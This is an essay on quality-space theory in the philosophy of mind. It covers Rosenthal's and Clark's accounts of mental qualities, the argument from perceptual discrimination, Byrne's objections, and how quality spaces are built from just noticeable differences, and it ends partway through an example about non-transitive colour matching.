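# The homomorphism between mental quality spaces and spaces of perceptible properties

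## Mental qualities, perceptible properties and the space that relates them

Quality-space theory, in the philosophy of mind, aims to explain what makes sensory states differ from one another, such as the visual states that occur in seeing red and in seeing green. Its chief developers, the American philosophers David Rosenthal and Austen Clark, hold that such states have properties called mental qualities. In their view, the mental qualities of each sense form an ordering, or space, and a quality's position relative to the others makes it the quality it is. They also hold that this ordering mirrors the ordering of the colours, pitches or odours that the perceiver can tell apart.

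A ripe tomato is red before anyone looks at it, and it stays red when everyone leaves the room. Its redness is a perceptible property, a property of things that a perceiver can detect with some sense. A woman who looks at the tomato in good light and then at an orange can tell the two colours apart, so her visual state must change as she looks from one to the other. The property that her state has when she looks at the tomato, and by which she tells red things from orange ones, is a mental quality. A convention that goes back to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars marks mental qualities with a star, so red* is the property of the visual state and red is the colour of the tomato.

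Red is a property of an object, whereas red* is a mental quality, a property of a person's state, and a state can have red* without being red. Byrne, who denies that there are mental qualities, quotes Rosenthal on this difference in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*. A person looking at a tomato sees its red but does not see red*, which is a feature of her seeing. Red and red* usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. A tomato in a closed refrigerator is red though it puts nobody in a red* state, and a person with a red afterimage is in a red* state though she sees nothing red. The theory does not cover thoughts and desires, since on Rosenthal's view the mere thought that tomatoes are red has no mental quality.

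Many philosophers believe that nobody can say anything informative about what red* is. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, recounts that Ned Block answered the question with Louis Armstrong's quip about jazz, that those who have to ask will never know. Rosenthal replies that the difficulty arises only if one tries to describe each quality on its own. Red is more like orange than it is like green, and red* is more like orange* than it is like green*. Enough comparisons of this sort give each quality a unique position in a space of similar and dissimilar qualities. Red and red* need not resemble each other, just as the printed symbol for a high note need not be high-pitched. According to Meehan (2001), in *Spatial Experience, Sensory Qualities, and the Visual Field*, they are counterparts because they occupy the same position, each in its own family.

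The same treatment extends to sounds, odours, tastes, pressure and pain. The theory's defenders disagree about whether it extends to location, and a puzzle of Byrne's shows why this matters. Someone who sees a red marble and a green marble seems to be in a state that is both red* and green*, which is hard to understand if those qualities are as unlike as red and green. Meehan answers that the person has two sensations, which differ in their mental counterparts of location as well as of colour. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, rejects mental locations and proposes that sensing picks out a place by one mechanism and assigns qualities to it by another. Rosenthal sides with Meehan, partly because people can discriminate where a sound comes from just as they can discriminate its pitch.

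### Qualities without consciousness

Rosenthal treats what a mental quality is and what makes a state conscious as separate questions, and quality-space theory answers only the first. He answers the second with higher-order-thought theory. Such theories aim to explain how conscious mental states differ from other mental states, as Rosenthal (2026) says in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. On higher-order-thought theory, a state is conscious when the person in it is aware of being in it through a suitable thought that they are in it.

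Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, call the two theories independent though complementary. A state can therefore have a mental quality without being conscious. For example, a person could be in a red* state without being aware of it. Likewise, even if someone showed that a machine had states with mental qualities, it would remain an open question whether any of those states was conscious.

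Many philosophers think that sensory qualities cannot occur without consciousness, because they take consciousness to be part of what a sensory quality is. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) cites experiments against this view. Anthony Marcel reported in 1983 that people guessed the colours of masked stimuli with better than 80 per cent accuracy, though they reported not seeing them. The masked stimuli also affected how people processed later stimuli, an effect called priming. People with blindsight respond similarly to colours in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Liam Norman and colleagues found in 2014 that a masked stimulus primed the mask, which people did see, if the two matched in surface colour. Rosenthal infers that the unseen match was a match in mental quality.

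A sceptic can accept all these results and still resist that inference. Some deny that genuine unconscious perception occurs at all. Others might attribute the guessing and priming to subpersonal processing, meaning events in the nervous system that are not mental states of the person. Rosenthal answers that if such processing were enough for unconscious discrimination, it would also be enough for conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then have no role. It is not clear that this follows. A reflex can pull a hand away from a stove and so can a decision, but this does not show that decisions have no effect.

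Rosenthal's better evidence comes from Diana Raffman, whose subjects saw everything consciously. She showed them adjacent colour patches that were either the same or differed by less than they could consciously notice, with any difference always towards longer wavelengths. When subjects judged a pair to be the same, a disc appeared, and they adjusted its hue to match the pair. Their settings moved more or less systematically with the wavelengths of the patches, even though they had judged the patches in each pair to be identical. Since they were matching colours that they saw, it is awkward to say that nothing mental guided the match. The experiment most directly supports the claim that a conscious state can have qualitative detail of which the person is unaware. It is a further step to claim that some mental qualities are wholly unconscious, which Rosenthal calls the natural explanation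 of the guessing and priming results.

### From Sellars to Rosenthal

Philosophers have long distinguished the properties of things from the properties of sensations, and Clark finds a version of the distinction in Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century writing. The idea that a shared structure links the two comes from Sellars, in work from 1956 onwards. Sellars imagined a theorist who introduces the term "sense impression" for a hypothetical inner episode that helps to explain perception. To give these episodes properties, the theorist takes a red triangular wafer as the model for an impression of a red triangle. But an impression cannot be red in the way that a wafer is, so the theorist keeps only the pattern of resemblances and differences among the colours, and credits impressions with "counterpart properties" that stand in the same pattern. Sellars's account contains most of the later theory,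 but it does not include a procedure for finding out what the pattern is for a given perceiver.

Nelson Goodman studied how to derive such a pattern from very simple judgements, which he called "order from indifference". Suppose one colour sample looks the same as a second, and the second looks the same as a third, but the first and third look different. Then the second sample's quality belongs between the other two. With enough matches and mismatches, one can order a whole range of appearances. W. V. Quine applied the ordering to the psychology of learning. A child who learns the word "red" from a few examples must already treat some things as more alike than others, and Quine concluded that some spacing of qualities is innate.

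Clark explained how to derive such orders in *Sensory Qualities* (1993) and returned to the subject in *A Theory of Sentience*. In the later book, he distinguishes two senses of "quality space": an ordering of how things appear, such as the apple's looking red, and an ordering of the properties of internal states that make things appear that way. Clark treats the step from appearances to internal states as a change of subject, and he models it on an inference Thomas Young made in 1801. People already knew that they could match the look of any coloured light by mixing three primaries and adjusting their amounts. Young inferred that the retina must have at least three kinds of colour-sensitive receptor, and probably no more. He reasoned from how lights look to the make-up of the perceiver, but his conclusion was about receptors, so the case is a precedent for Clark's kind of inference but doesn't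 prove that red* exists.

Rosenthal's contribution begins with his 1991 paper "The Independence of Consciousness and Sensory Quality". *Lovely and Suspect Qualities*, Dennett's (1991) commentary on that paper, describes a family of intuitions that keep the problem of consciousness insoluble, and credits Rosenthal with separating them. Rosenthal also came to disagree with Clark, who wanted to define the space by the similarities among the qualities themselves, with no mention of stimuli. Rosenthal objects that people's judgements about their own experiences are unreliable and hard to check, whereas an experimenter can control exactly which stimulus a person faces. He therefore builds the space from just noticeable differences, the smallest differences between stimuli that the person can detect, and derives the qualities from it.

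### The homomorphism claim and three ways to read it

In a 2001 paper that Byrne quotes, Rosenthal wrote that the similarities and differences between each mental colour and all the others are "homomorphic to the similarities and differences" between its physical counterpart and the other physical colours. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves stated relations but may map several items to the same one. Byrne points out that Rosenthal's claim therefore allows physical colours to differ without a corresponding difference between mental colours, whereas an isomorphism would require a one-to-one match.

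Rosenthal's sentence describes two patterns and the match between them, but not what a red* state does. Elsewhere he makes the state's use central, describing the mental quality in a perception of red as the property "which enables us to pick out physically red objects". "Enables" could cover only a state that is being used now, or also one that is available for use. A third reading leaves out use and keeps only the match.

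On the actual-discrimination reading, a state has a mental quality only while the system in that state is using it to discriminate stimuli. On the dispositional reading, a state has a mental quality if it belongs to a set of states that equip the system to discriminate stimuli, whether or not the system is doing so now. On the structural reading, a state has a mental quality if its relations to other states match the relations among perceptible properties, regardless of how the system uses those states.

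Suppose that the woman from the kitchen is now asleep in a dark room, and that she dreams of a tomato and is in the same visual state as when she saw the real one. On the actual-discrimination reading, her state is not red*, because she is discriminating nothing by sight. On the dispositional reading, it is red*, because it is one of the states by which she would tell the tomato from the orange if someone woke her and switched on a lamp. On the structural reading, it is also red*, because it is related to her other possible visual states as red is related to the other colours.

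Suppose that during the night an injury permanently cuts all these states off from her eyes and from everything she does, but leaves their relations to one another intact, and she goes on dreaming. She could not use them to tell a tomato from an orange even in daylight. On the dispositional reading, her state is no longer red*, while on the structural reading it is as red* as before.

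## The argument from discrimination to mental qualities

All three readings take it for granted that perceivers have mental qualities, and that these line up with the properties that perceivers can tell apart. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, argue for both claims by asking what a creature needs in order to discriminate. To discriminate two stimuli is to respond differently to them because of a difference between them, whether or not one is aware of doing so. Rosenthal gave much the same argument in 2025. It has four premises and a conclusion:

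1. Perceiving involves discriminating among the properties that a sense can detect.
2. To discriminate two properties, a creature must be able to be in two types of state, one for each property, and the two types must differ in some psychological property.
3. In conscious perception, the states that enable a creature to discriminate do so by differing in mental quality.
4. Creatures make largely the same discriminations when they perceive unconsciously.
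5. So mental qualities are the psychological properties that enable creatures to discriminate, whether or not the perceiving is conscious.

Suppose that the woman in the kitchen puts tomatoes in one bowl and oranges in another. If she were in the same type of visual state whichever fruit she looked at, her vision could not guide her hand to the right bowl, so her states must differ. Since she sees the fruit consciously, she knows one way they differ, which is that one is red* and the other is orange*. Now suppose that someone flashes pictures of the fruit on a screen so briefly that she reports seeing nothing, yet she correctly guesses which fruit each one shows. Her states must have differed this time too, and Young and colleagues think it natural to conclude that they differed in the same way.

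This conclusion does not follow logically, because her unconscious states might differ in some other respect that would also let her discriminate the properties. Young and colleagues describe the step from discriminable properties to mental qualities as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to infer measles from a fever and a rash. A theorist works out which properties a perceiver can discriminate and then posits the qualities that would best explain how she does it, rather than comparing the two spaces directly.

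The inference is therefore only as good as the case against other explanations. Unconscious discrimination may depend on events in the nervous system that are not mental. Or seeing red and seeing orange may differ only in which colour the person is aware of, so that explaining the difference doesn't require red* and orange*. In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal give naive realism as an example of a view without mental qualities. Naive realists hold that perceiving is simply a relation between a perceiver and the object she perceives.

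### Three senses of "fixed by"

Rosenthal often speaks of fixing mental qualities by their role in discrimination. This could mean that discrimination is evidence for a mental quality, that it individuates the quality, or that it is what the quality consists in. Suppose the woman has two brass keys, one for the front door and one for the shed. When she finds that a key turns in one lock but not the other, she has evidence that the two keys have different cuts. She might also individuate kinds of key by the locks they open, so that two keys are of the same kind if and only if they open the same locks. Finally, she might hold that being a front-door key consists in nothing more than being able to open the front door.

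Rosenthal makes all three claims. On evidence, he argues that we can find out which qualities a person has only from her reports and from what she can discriminate, and that her reports are the poorer guide. He cites experiments in which participants matched colours more slowly and less accurately when asked to match how the colours looked to them than when asked to match the colours of the objects. (The meaning of "less accurately" is unclear here, since he also holds that only discrimination can check a report of how a colour looks.) On individuation, he says that what distinguishes each quality is that it enables a person to discriminate one stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. He also writes of a "constitutive tie" between mental qualities and perceptual functioning, and Berger and Brown go as far as to say that mental red "just is" the property of visual states by which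 people distinguish red from the other colours.

The argument best supports the claim about evidence. If the woman sorts the fruit correctly by sight, her visual states differ. Her sorting is then evidence of a difference in quality, provided that conscious visual states enable her to sort because they differ in quality.

To individuate mental qualities, we need a rule for when two qualities are the same as well as for when they differ, and the premises supply only the rule for difference. They imply that two colours a person can tell apart put her in states with different qualities, but not that two colours she cannot tell apart put her in states with the same quality. Two lights might produce slightly different qualities without the difference affecting anything she does. Rosenthal holds that the finest discriminations a person can make will capture any difference that her awareness could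 reveal, which leaves no reason to posit further differences. This argument from economy is reasonable, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that two people could make the same discriminations while their qualities were inverted relative to each other.

Young and colleagues cite a perceptual learning experiment in which people who could not smell a certain odour became able to detect and discriminate it after repeated exposure. The experiment shows that these people gained new discriminations. On Young and colleagues' theory, they also gained new mental qualities, but that conclusion relies on the rule that finer discrimination brings more qualities, so the result cannot be evidence for that rule.

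The argument gives little support to the constitutive claim and may even conflict with it. It concludes that mental qualities are what enable creatures to discriminate. A key's pattern of cuts enables it to open a door, but the pattern is not the same thing as the ability to open the door. If red* were just the ability to tell red from other colours, then saying that the woman can tell red apart because of red* would amount to saying that she can do it because she can do it. A defender could reply that "red*" works as "gene" did before anyone knew that genes are made of DNA, when biologists used the word for whatever transmits inherited traits. But in that case the role identifies which property red* is and leaves open what that property consists in.

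Rosenthal also supports the constitutive claim by pointing out that we describe the quality in a perception of red by saying what it enables us to pick out. But we also describe a key as the front-door key, and it would be the same piece of brass if someone changed the lock. Berger and Rosenthal have a better argument, against Ned Block's comparison of mental qualities with paint. A painter can use the same shade of paint to represent different colours in different pictures, so perhaps the same mental quality could represent different colours in different people. Berger and Rosenthal reply that we can identify a shade of paint without knowing what it represents, but we have no effective way to identify a mental quality apart from its corresponding perceptible property. If they are right, we have good reason to individuate qualities by discrimination, because we have nothing else to use. The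 argument gives weaker support to the claim that a quality consists in its role, because what a thing is need not depend on how we can identify it.

### Whether there must be two states, and whether they must be mental

The premise that perceiving involves discriminating is plausible, except perhaps when a single uniform colour fills a person's whole visual field, leaving her nothing to discriminate it from. Rosenthal notes that such a display, called a Ganzfeld, typically disorients people and causes hallucinations. This suggests that human vision depends heavily on boundaries between colours, but it does not show that someone in a red Ganzfeld fails to see red before becoming disoriented.

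The premise that discriminating takes two types of state is more secure for some tasks than for others. If the woman picks tomatoes on Monday and leaves oranges on Tuesday, she must respond to each fruit when the other is absent, and it is hard to see how she could do so without a different state for each. But when two patches lie side by side, a mechanism that responded only to the edge between them could register that they differ without having a different state for each patch. Experimenters often test just noticeable differences with adjacent samples, so success on such a test does not by itself show that each sample has its own mental quality.

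It is harder to show that the two types of state differ in a psychological property, as the argument requires. Cells in the retina also respond differently to different lights, and even a thermostat has different states for warm and cold rooms. Tyler Burge distinguishes states that merely register sensory information, such as those in the retina, from perceptual representations. Someone might object that the argument establishes only states of the first kind. Berger and Rosenthal reply that mental qualities can be accurate or inaccurate, since a red* state is accurate if and only if it results from something red. But one could write a similar condition for a retinal cell, so this reply does not yet distinguish perceptual representation from mere registration.

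Berger and Brown give a more useful answer. They say that qualitative states belong to the person, can be and often are conscious, and typically cause her to have thoughts about what she perceives, and that none of this is true of a retinal state. Their answer works well for the woman sorting fruit in good light, but less well for unconscious discrimination, where the person often has no thoughts about the stimulus until someone asks her to guess.

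Young and colleagues also have an experimental reason to separate mental qualities from early visual processing. On the standard account of colour vision, the optic nerve codes red against green, so a stronger signal for one means a weaker signal for the other, and nobody should be able to see a reddish green. But when experimenters held an image of adjacent red and green stripes still on the retina, some people reported seeing reddish green. Young and colleagues suggest that the cortex fills in the colours at a later stage, and conclude that the underlying machinery does not determine which mental qualities there are. The conclusion seems right, but it is odd that the evidence for reddish green* is what people said they saw, when the theory is supposed to rest on what they can discriminate.

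### Discrimination finer than awareness

The premise about unconscious perception is the most disputed. Rosenthal supports it partly with experiments in which people consciously saw the stimuli but discriminated them more finely than they were aware of doing. In Raffman's experiment, for example, subjects' settings of a disc followed differences between patches they had judged identical. Rosenthal holds that their conscious qualities had an unconscious aspect. A less dramatic possibility is that the differences were conscious but too slight to change the judgement. The settings could still reflect them, because a disc can be adjusted by tiny amounts, whereas a judgement of "same" is all or nothing. On either explanation, the subjects' visual states seem to have been more detailed than their judgements about them.

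Rosenthal also describes work by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues (2020), who showed people images for microseconds to find the threshold between being able to tell that something had appeared and being able to tell what it was. Below that threshold, participants said that they could not identify the image, but when they had to choose between answers, they chose correctly well above chance. Rosenthal says that Amerio and colleagues (2024), who studied the perception of small misalignments between lines, report similar findings, though he gives no details. Beauny's result bears on mental qualities only indirectly. On Berger and Rosenthal's account, recognising what kind of thing one sees takes concepts as well as qualities, so a correct identification does not show which of the two was unconscious.

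Ian Phillips, a philosopher who has argued that perception is always conscious, would explain much of this evidence differently. As Byrne summarises his objections, a masked stimulus might make later perceptual processing easier without representing any quality that the person perceives. People with blindsight might have very poor conscious vision and be cautious about claiming to see anything. Byrne adds that some people might have a conscious experience that they fail to notice or remember. Beauny's participants could similarly have had an impression of the image that was too faint for them to vouch for but strong enough to help them choose between answers.

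Rosenthal agrees that caution affects what people report but denies that it makes their reports misleading. Psychologists use "criterion" for how much evidence a person needs before she says that she saw something. On Rosenthal's view, a perception is conscious only if the person takes herself to be perceiving, so a stricter criterion leaves her with fewer conscious perceptions, and her reports are still correct. Because this reply depends on his view of consciousness, it gives no reason to reject the idea that a faint experience can be conscious even if the person having it would not report it. The two sides could agree about every response a participant makes and still disagree about whether her perception was conscious.

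If Phillips is right, the argument loses its fourth premise and keeps the other three. One could still hold that conscious perceivers have mental qualities and that these match the properties they can discriminate, but one would have to give up the claim that the qualities can occur without consciousness. Young and colleagues defend that claim against theorists who think we can know about qualities only through introspection.

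Even if Phillips is wrong and people do discriminate unconsciously, a sceptic can attribute this to subpersonal processing. Rosenthal replies that conscious qualities would then have no role in explaining discrimination either, since the same processing would explain it. His reply has some force where performance is much the same with and without awareness, because it would be strange to give two very different explanations of the same ability. He mentions a monkey with blindsight whose behaviour was extraordinarily detailed and natural. But in many of the human cases, people guess only because an experimenter asks them to, and it is less strange to suppose that a different process explains their guesses.

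Conscious qualities could be idle in discrimination without being idle altogether. Subpersonal processing might do the sorting in both cases, while conscious qualities enable a person to think and talk about the colours she sees. Rosenthal finds it hard to accept that conscious qualities play no part in discrimination, and most people would probably agree with him. But a sceptic who does accept it is rejecting the third premise, and the charge of idleness does not refute her, because she can say that conscious qualities have another function.

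### Byrne's case against mental qualities

Byrne also rejects the third premise, for the simpler reason that he thinks there are no mental qualities to differ. He argues as follows:

1. If there are mental qualities, then the word "red" has a double meaning.
2. The word "red" does not have a double meaning.
3. So there are no mental qualities.

Rosenthal himself defends the double meaning. He holds that "red" stands for one property in "red tomato" and another, red*, in "red experience". Byrne bases his first premise on Rosenthal's claim that people can easily detect mental qualities by introspection. If everyone with normal colour vision can notice red* in themselves, one would expect the language to have a word for it.

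Byrne defends his second premise by answering two of Rosenthal's arguments. One concerns the phrase "red experience", which philosophers use for an experience of a red physical object. Rosenthal infers that "red" in this phrase must mean "of a red physical object", which is not what it means in "red tomato". Byrne replies that "red experience" is an idiom, like "red tape". Someone who knows the words "red" and "cucumber" will understand "red cucumber" on first hearing it, but has to learn the meaning of "red tape" as a whole. Nobody looks for a special meaning of "red" in "red tape", and Byrne sees no more reason to look for one in "red experience".

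Rosenthal's other argument concerns afterimages. Someone who stares at a green square and then at a white wall may truly say that she has a red afterimage. An afterimage cannot reflect or emit light, so it seems unlikely to have the colour that a tomato has, and Rosenthal concludes that "red" here describes her visual state. Byrne thinks that she is talking about the patch that seems to be on the wall, not her experience of it. Perhaps, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart held, there is no such patch, only the experience of seeming to see one. In that case "This afterimage is red" is not true, and Rosenthal's argument fails because it depends on that sentence being true. Byrne also points out that she could call her afterimage exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" had a different meaning for each, the comparison should sound as odd as "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy",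 but it sounds normal.

Byrne seems right about ordinary speech, so a defender would do better to deny that mental qualities require a double meaning. She could say that they are hard to notice, which would explain why we have no word for them. Byrne objects that Rosenthal cannot give this answer, because on higher-order-thought theory a person consciously sees red only if she has a thought about red*. That is a problem for someone who holds both of Rosenthal's theories, but the argument from discrimination does not rely on higher-order thoughts. A defender could treat mental qualities as theoretical posits that we know by their effects. But she could then no longer treat it as obvious, as Young and colleagues do, that conscious states differ in mental quality. She would have to defend that premise too as part of the best explanation.

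People can also notice something easily without having a special word for it. Cooks know the smell of burnt sugar well, but their only name for it mentions sugar. People can refer to red* in the same way, as the quality of an experience of red, with "red" in its ordinary sense. This fits Rosenthal's remark that we describe mental qualities by the properties they enable us to discern. It also partly answers Byrne's point about higher-order thoughts. Berger and Brown take mental red to be a distinctively visual way of representing red, and they suggest that the thought that makes a visual experience of red conscious is roughly that one is aware of perceptible red in that way. A person could have that thought without any second meaning of "red".

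On this interpretation, defenders of mental qualities are closer to Byrne than his argument suggests. In place of Rosenthal's theory, Byrne recommends a view that Fred Dretske once held, that seeing red differs from seeing green because the two experiences make a person aware of different colours. But something about the woman's state must explain why it makes her aware of red and not of green, and defenders can say that this is all they mean by red*. They would still disagree with Byrne about whether a person can be in a red* state unconsciously. Byrne accepts that on Dretske's view anyone who perceives a colour has a conscious experience of it, so he needs Phillips to be right that there is no unconscious perception.

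## How the space is built and what the mapping preserves

Rosenthal builds the space of qualities from just noticeable differences, or JNDs. Two stimuli are a JND apart for a person at a given time if she can tell that they differ but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer.

Suppose an experimenter wants to map the greys the woman in the kitchen can see. He puts two identical grey cards in front of her and keeps replacing one with a slightly lighter card until she can tell the two apart. Her answers will vary from trial to trial, so he shows her each pair many times and counts her as discriminating it if she says "different" on a fixed share of the trials, which is sometimes set at half and sometimes higher. She need not be aware of any difference, since he can also ask her to guess. He has to keep everything else constant because, according to Clark, a colour match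 depends on the observer, the state to which her eyes have adapted, the lighting, the surround, and the angle and size at which she sees the samples.

Once the experimenter has a card that the subject can only just tell from the first, he looks for one that she can only just tell from the second. He continues in both directions until he has a row of cards from dark to light. If a further change produces a stimulus that she cannot perceive at all, such as a tone too high for her to hear, he has reached an edge of the space.

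He may also find a card that has no place in the row. Suppose he adds red pigment to a card from the middle until she can only just tell it from the original, and she can also tell it from the greys on either side. A card in a row has only one nearest neighbour on each side, and the greys already fill both places. He must therefore put the pinkish card above or below the row, which gives the space a second dimension. Young and colleagues add dimensions in this way whenever the discriminations require them. Three dimensions, hue, saturation and brightness, are enough for the colours experimenters usually test. Clark warns that the number depends on the samples. Gloss, shadows and translucency require further dimensions, and brown does not occur among isolated coloured lights because it depends on a bright surround.

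Warmth and cold seem to need only one dimension. Smell needs many more, and Young and colleagues know of no attempt to build its space from just-noticeable differences (JNDs). They calculate that 1,000 odorous molecules could form about 3 × 10²³ ten-part mixtures. Even if each mixture smelled the same as a trillion others, there would be some 300 billion odours. They estimate that the space for 1,000 molecules and all their mixtures would have about ten dimensions. They reach this figure by placing four molecules at the corners of a square, eight at the corners of a cube, and so on, doubling the number with each added dimension. Each mixture lies between its components.

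The estimate is probably too low. The diagonals of a square cross, so an equal mixture of the molecules at two opposite corners would have the same position, and so the same smell, as an equal mixture of the other two. Young and colleagues themselves say such lines must not cross, because nobody has found two different mixtures that smell the same. If every mixture had its own smell, *n* molecules would need *n* − 1 dimensions, one for each proportion that can vary independently.

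In the last step, the theorist extrapolates from stimuli to mental qualities. The argument from discrimination requires a distinct quality for each position in the space of stimuli, and the qualities have the same arrangement as the positions.

Mapping a whole sense this way would be impractical, since people can distinguish about 340,000 tones and between 2.3 and 7.5 million colours, by the estimates that Young and colleagues cite. Rosenthal offers the procedure as an account of how one could in principle generate the space, and he also uses it to tell one sense from another. Young and colleagues seem too generous in calling the colour space based on JNDs "well-established". In *Quantifying the subjective*, a history of attempts to measure colour experience, Isaac (2013) counts only one serious attempt to apply the JND method to it directly.

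### Similarity judgements as a shortcut

Researchers build the space using multidimensional scaling. An experimenter shows a person three samples and asks whether the first is more like the second or the third. After many such judgements, the experimenter looks for an arrangement of points in which more similar samples lie closer together. If the person says that orange is more like red than like green, the point for orange must lie nearer to the point for red than to the point for green. The experimenter uses the fewest dimensions that fit the answers. Twenty samples make 1,140 sets of three, so the work is manageable.

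Rosenthal accepts scaling as a shortcut but not as an account of what mental qualities are. One reason is that he distrusts people's judgements about their own experiences. Another is that relative similarity is often unclear. It is hard to say, for example, whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. He also points out that nobody can ask an animal such questions, whereas an experimenter can train one to respond differently to stimuli that are a JND apart.

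To solve the last problem, Clark has suggested a method he took from Quine. An experimenter trains a pigeon to peck at one colour, then checks whether it also pecks at a second but not a third. If it does, the first colour is more similar for that pigeon to the second than to the third. Rosenthal replies that the results would probably depend on which response the experimenter trained, and that Quine admitted this similarity relation would leave many stimuli unconnected. Rosenthal also doubts that the rates at which animals confuse stimuli would be informative enough for scaling.

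Not all of these objections count against scaling itself. A person can judge the similarity of three cards without judging her experiences of them, and Rosenthal allows that one could scale stimuli and then extrapolate. The experimenter would have the same control over the cards as in a JND test. The remaining worry is that distant comparisons have no clear meaning, which one could test by checking whether people answer the question about turquoise the same way each time.

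Rosenthal also needs a measure of similarity, and he gets it by counting. The fewer JNDs there are between two stimuli, the more alike are the corresponding qualities. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the change needed for a JND is roughly a constant fraction *k* of the stimulus one starts from. Isaac reports that for weights *k* was 1/30 when people rested their forearms on a table and 1/40 when they could heft the weights. Each JND then multiplies the weight by 1 + *k*, so the number of JNDs between a weight *S*₀ and a heavier weight *S* is

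*n* = log(*S*/*S*₀) / log(1 + *k*).

A weight and its double would be about 21 JNDs apart for a person with her arm on the table, and about 28 apart if she hefted them. By Rosenthal's measure, the two weights would produce less similar qualities when she hefted them. This may be true, since hefting involves her muscles as well as pressure on her skin.

It is less clear that every JND should count the same. Gustav Fechner assumed that each one adds an equal amount to the intensity of the experience. From this and Weber's finding, he derived the law that intensity grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Isaac calls Fechner's assumption a convention, which no experiment could test. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone challenged the related idea that differences people notice equally often are equal, arguing that it holds only if all the stimuli are equally ambiguous. If people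 vary more in how they judge untidy handwriting than neat handwriting, two untidy samples would have to differ more in quality than two neat ones for people to notice the difference as often.

Rosenthal does not need Weber's or Fechner's law, because he makes no assumption about the physical size of just noticeable differences (JNDs). He agrees with Clark that their size varies, but says there is no other measure of similarity. That may be a good reason to measure similarity in JNDs, but it doesn't show that all pairs of qualities ten JNDs apart are equally dissimilar. JNDs are a better guide to which qualities are neighbours than to how far apart distant ones are.

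### Neighbours or the whole space

Rosenthal and Clark also disagree about what makes a quality the one it is. In a space built by scaling, the position of each point depends on its distances from all the others. Clark accepts that the colours therefore have to be defined together. He defines orange, roughly, as a reddish yellow that is as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise, and he defines red, yellow and turquoise in the same way. Rosenthal calls this an "unfounded holism". He thinks that what makes a quality the one it is depends only on a particular stimulus and its barely discriminable neighbours.

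Suppose the lenses of the woman's eyes yellow with age, and she can no longer tell certain blues apart. On Rosenthal's account, she has the same quality as before when she looks at a tomato, because she can still tell its red from the neighbouring reds. On Clark's account, the relations that define red* have changed, so he must either say that red* has changed too or explain how it survives. He has a partial explanation, since he thinks we identify corresponding qualities much as anatomists identify the femur in any skeleton, by its relations to the other bones, even though no two skeletons are exactly alike.

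Rosenthal's local account has difficulty distinguishing one grey from another by their neighbours, because every grey in the middle of the row has one neighbour that is just noticeably darker and one that is just noticeably lighter. He could specify the neighbours by their own neighbours, but that would lead step by step to the whole row, and he instead mentions a particular stimulus.

Clark leaves stimuli out of his account of qualities because the same stimulus can look different to different people. When experimenters ask people with normal colour vision to pick a chip that is green with no trace of yellow or blue, each person's choice is consistent across trials but differs from other people's. The chip one person picks may look bluish to another. Both can discriminate it from its neighbours, so if that were enough to have a particular quality, both would have the same quality when they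 looked at the chip, even though it looks different to them.

A defender could say that Rosenthal intends his definition to apply to one person at a time, and that comparing people requires considering more of the space. Young and colleagues seem to agree, since they say that no perceptible property has a position independent of its relations to the others. JNDs would then be local relations, as Rosenthal says, but a quality's position would depend on the whole network of them. On this view, Rosenthal's disagreement with Clark is mainly about whether to build the network from discriminations or from similarities.

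### Homomorphism, isomorphism and the three spaces

A mathematical structure, as Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, explain, consists of one or more sets with relations or functions on them. Let *A* be a set with a relation *R*, and *B* a set with a relation *S*. A function *f* from *A* to *B* is a homomorphism if, for all *x* and *y* in *A*,

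if *R*(*x*, *y*), then *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

It is an isomorphism if it pairs each member of *A* with exactly one member of *B*, leaves no member of *B* out, and

*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).

A claim of homomorphism means little unless it specifies which relations the function preserves. If the relation in both sets is matching, a function that sends every colour to the same quality is a homomorphism, because that quality matches itself. But someone with only one colour quality could not tell a tomato from a lime by colour. Quality-space theory therefore needs a function that preserves discriminability, which means it sends any two stimuli the person can tell apart to different qualities.

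The theory also involves three spaces, which are easy to run together:

- The physical space contains the stimuli themselves, such as lights with their wavelengths and intensities.
- The discrimination space contains positions for those stimuli, which depend on what this perceiver can tell apart.
- The mental space contains her mental qualities.

The map from the physical space to the discrimination space is many-to-one, because some physically different stimuli, called metamers, are indistinguishable to the perceiver. For example, a mixture of several wavelengths can look exactly like light of a single wavelength. Weber found that a single silver thaler chilled almost to freezing could feel as heavy on a person's forehead as two at room temperature. The coins were metamers for weight only, since people could presumably still tell them apart by their temperature.

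This map preserves which stimuli the woman can discriminate, but not their physical order. Clark points out that orange is between red and yellow in the ordering of hues, and that this has nothing to do with 600 nanometres being between 580 and 620. Many combinations of wavelengths look orange, and they do not all lie between those that look red and those that look yellow.

The map from the discrimination space to the mental space is one-to-one, because the theory posits one quality for each position. The map pairs positions with the qualities a person can have, but a stimulus may not always produce the quality paired with its position. For example, a grey banana can produce a yellow* state in someone who knows what colour bananas usually are. Rosenthal says experimenters can avoid such effects when they test for JNDs.

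These distinctions help explain an apparent inconsistency. Rosenthal used the word "homomorphic" in the 2001 sentence that Byrne quotes, but in 2014 Young and colleagues, including Rosenthal, called the space of mental colours "isomorphic" to the space of perceptible colours. If "physical colours" includes metamers that differ from each other, we would expect a many-to-one map. The 2014 paper puts metamers in the same position before extrapolating to mental qualities, so the remaining map can be one-to-one. Joshua Gert and Andrew Lee have proposed rival models on which the match fails even when metamers share a position.

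### Four lights and a metamer

Assigning positions is harder than the procedure suggests, because matching is not transitive. Suppose the experimenter has four lights, with intensities of 10, 11, 12 and 14, and the woman matches any two that differ by less than 2. She matches 10 with 11, and 11 with 12, but she can tell 10 from 12.

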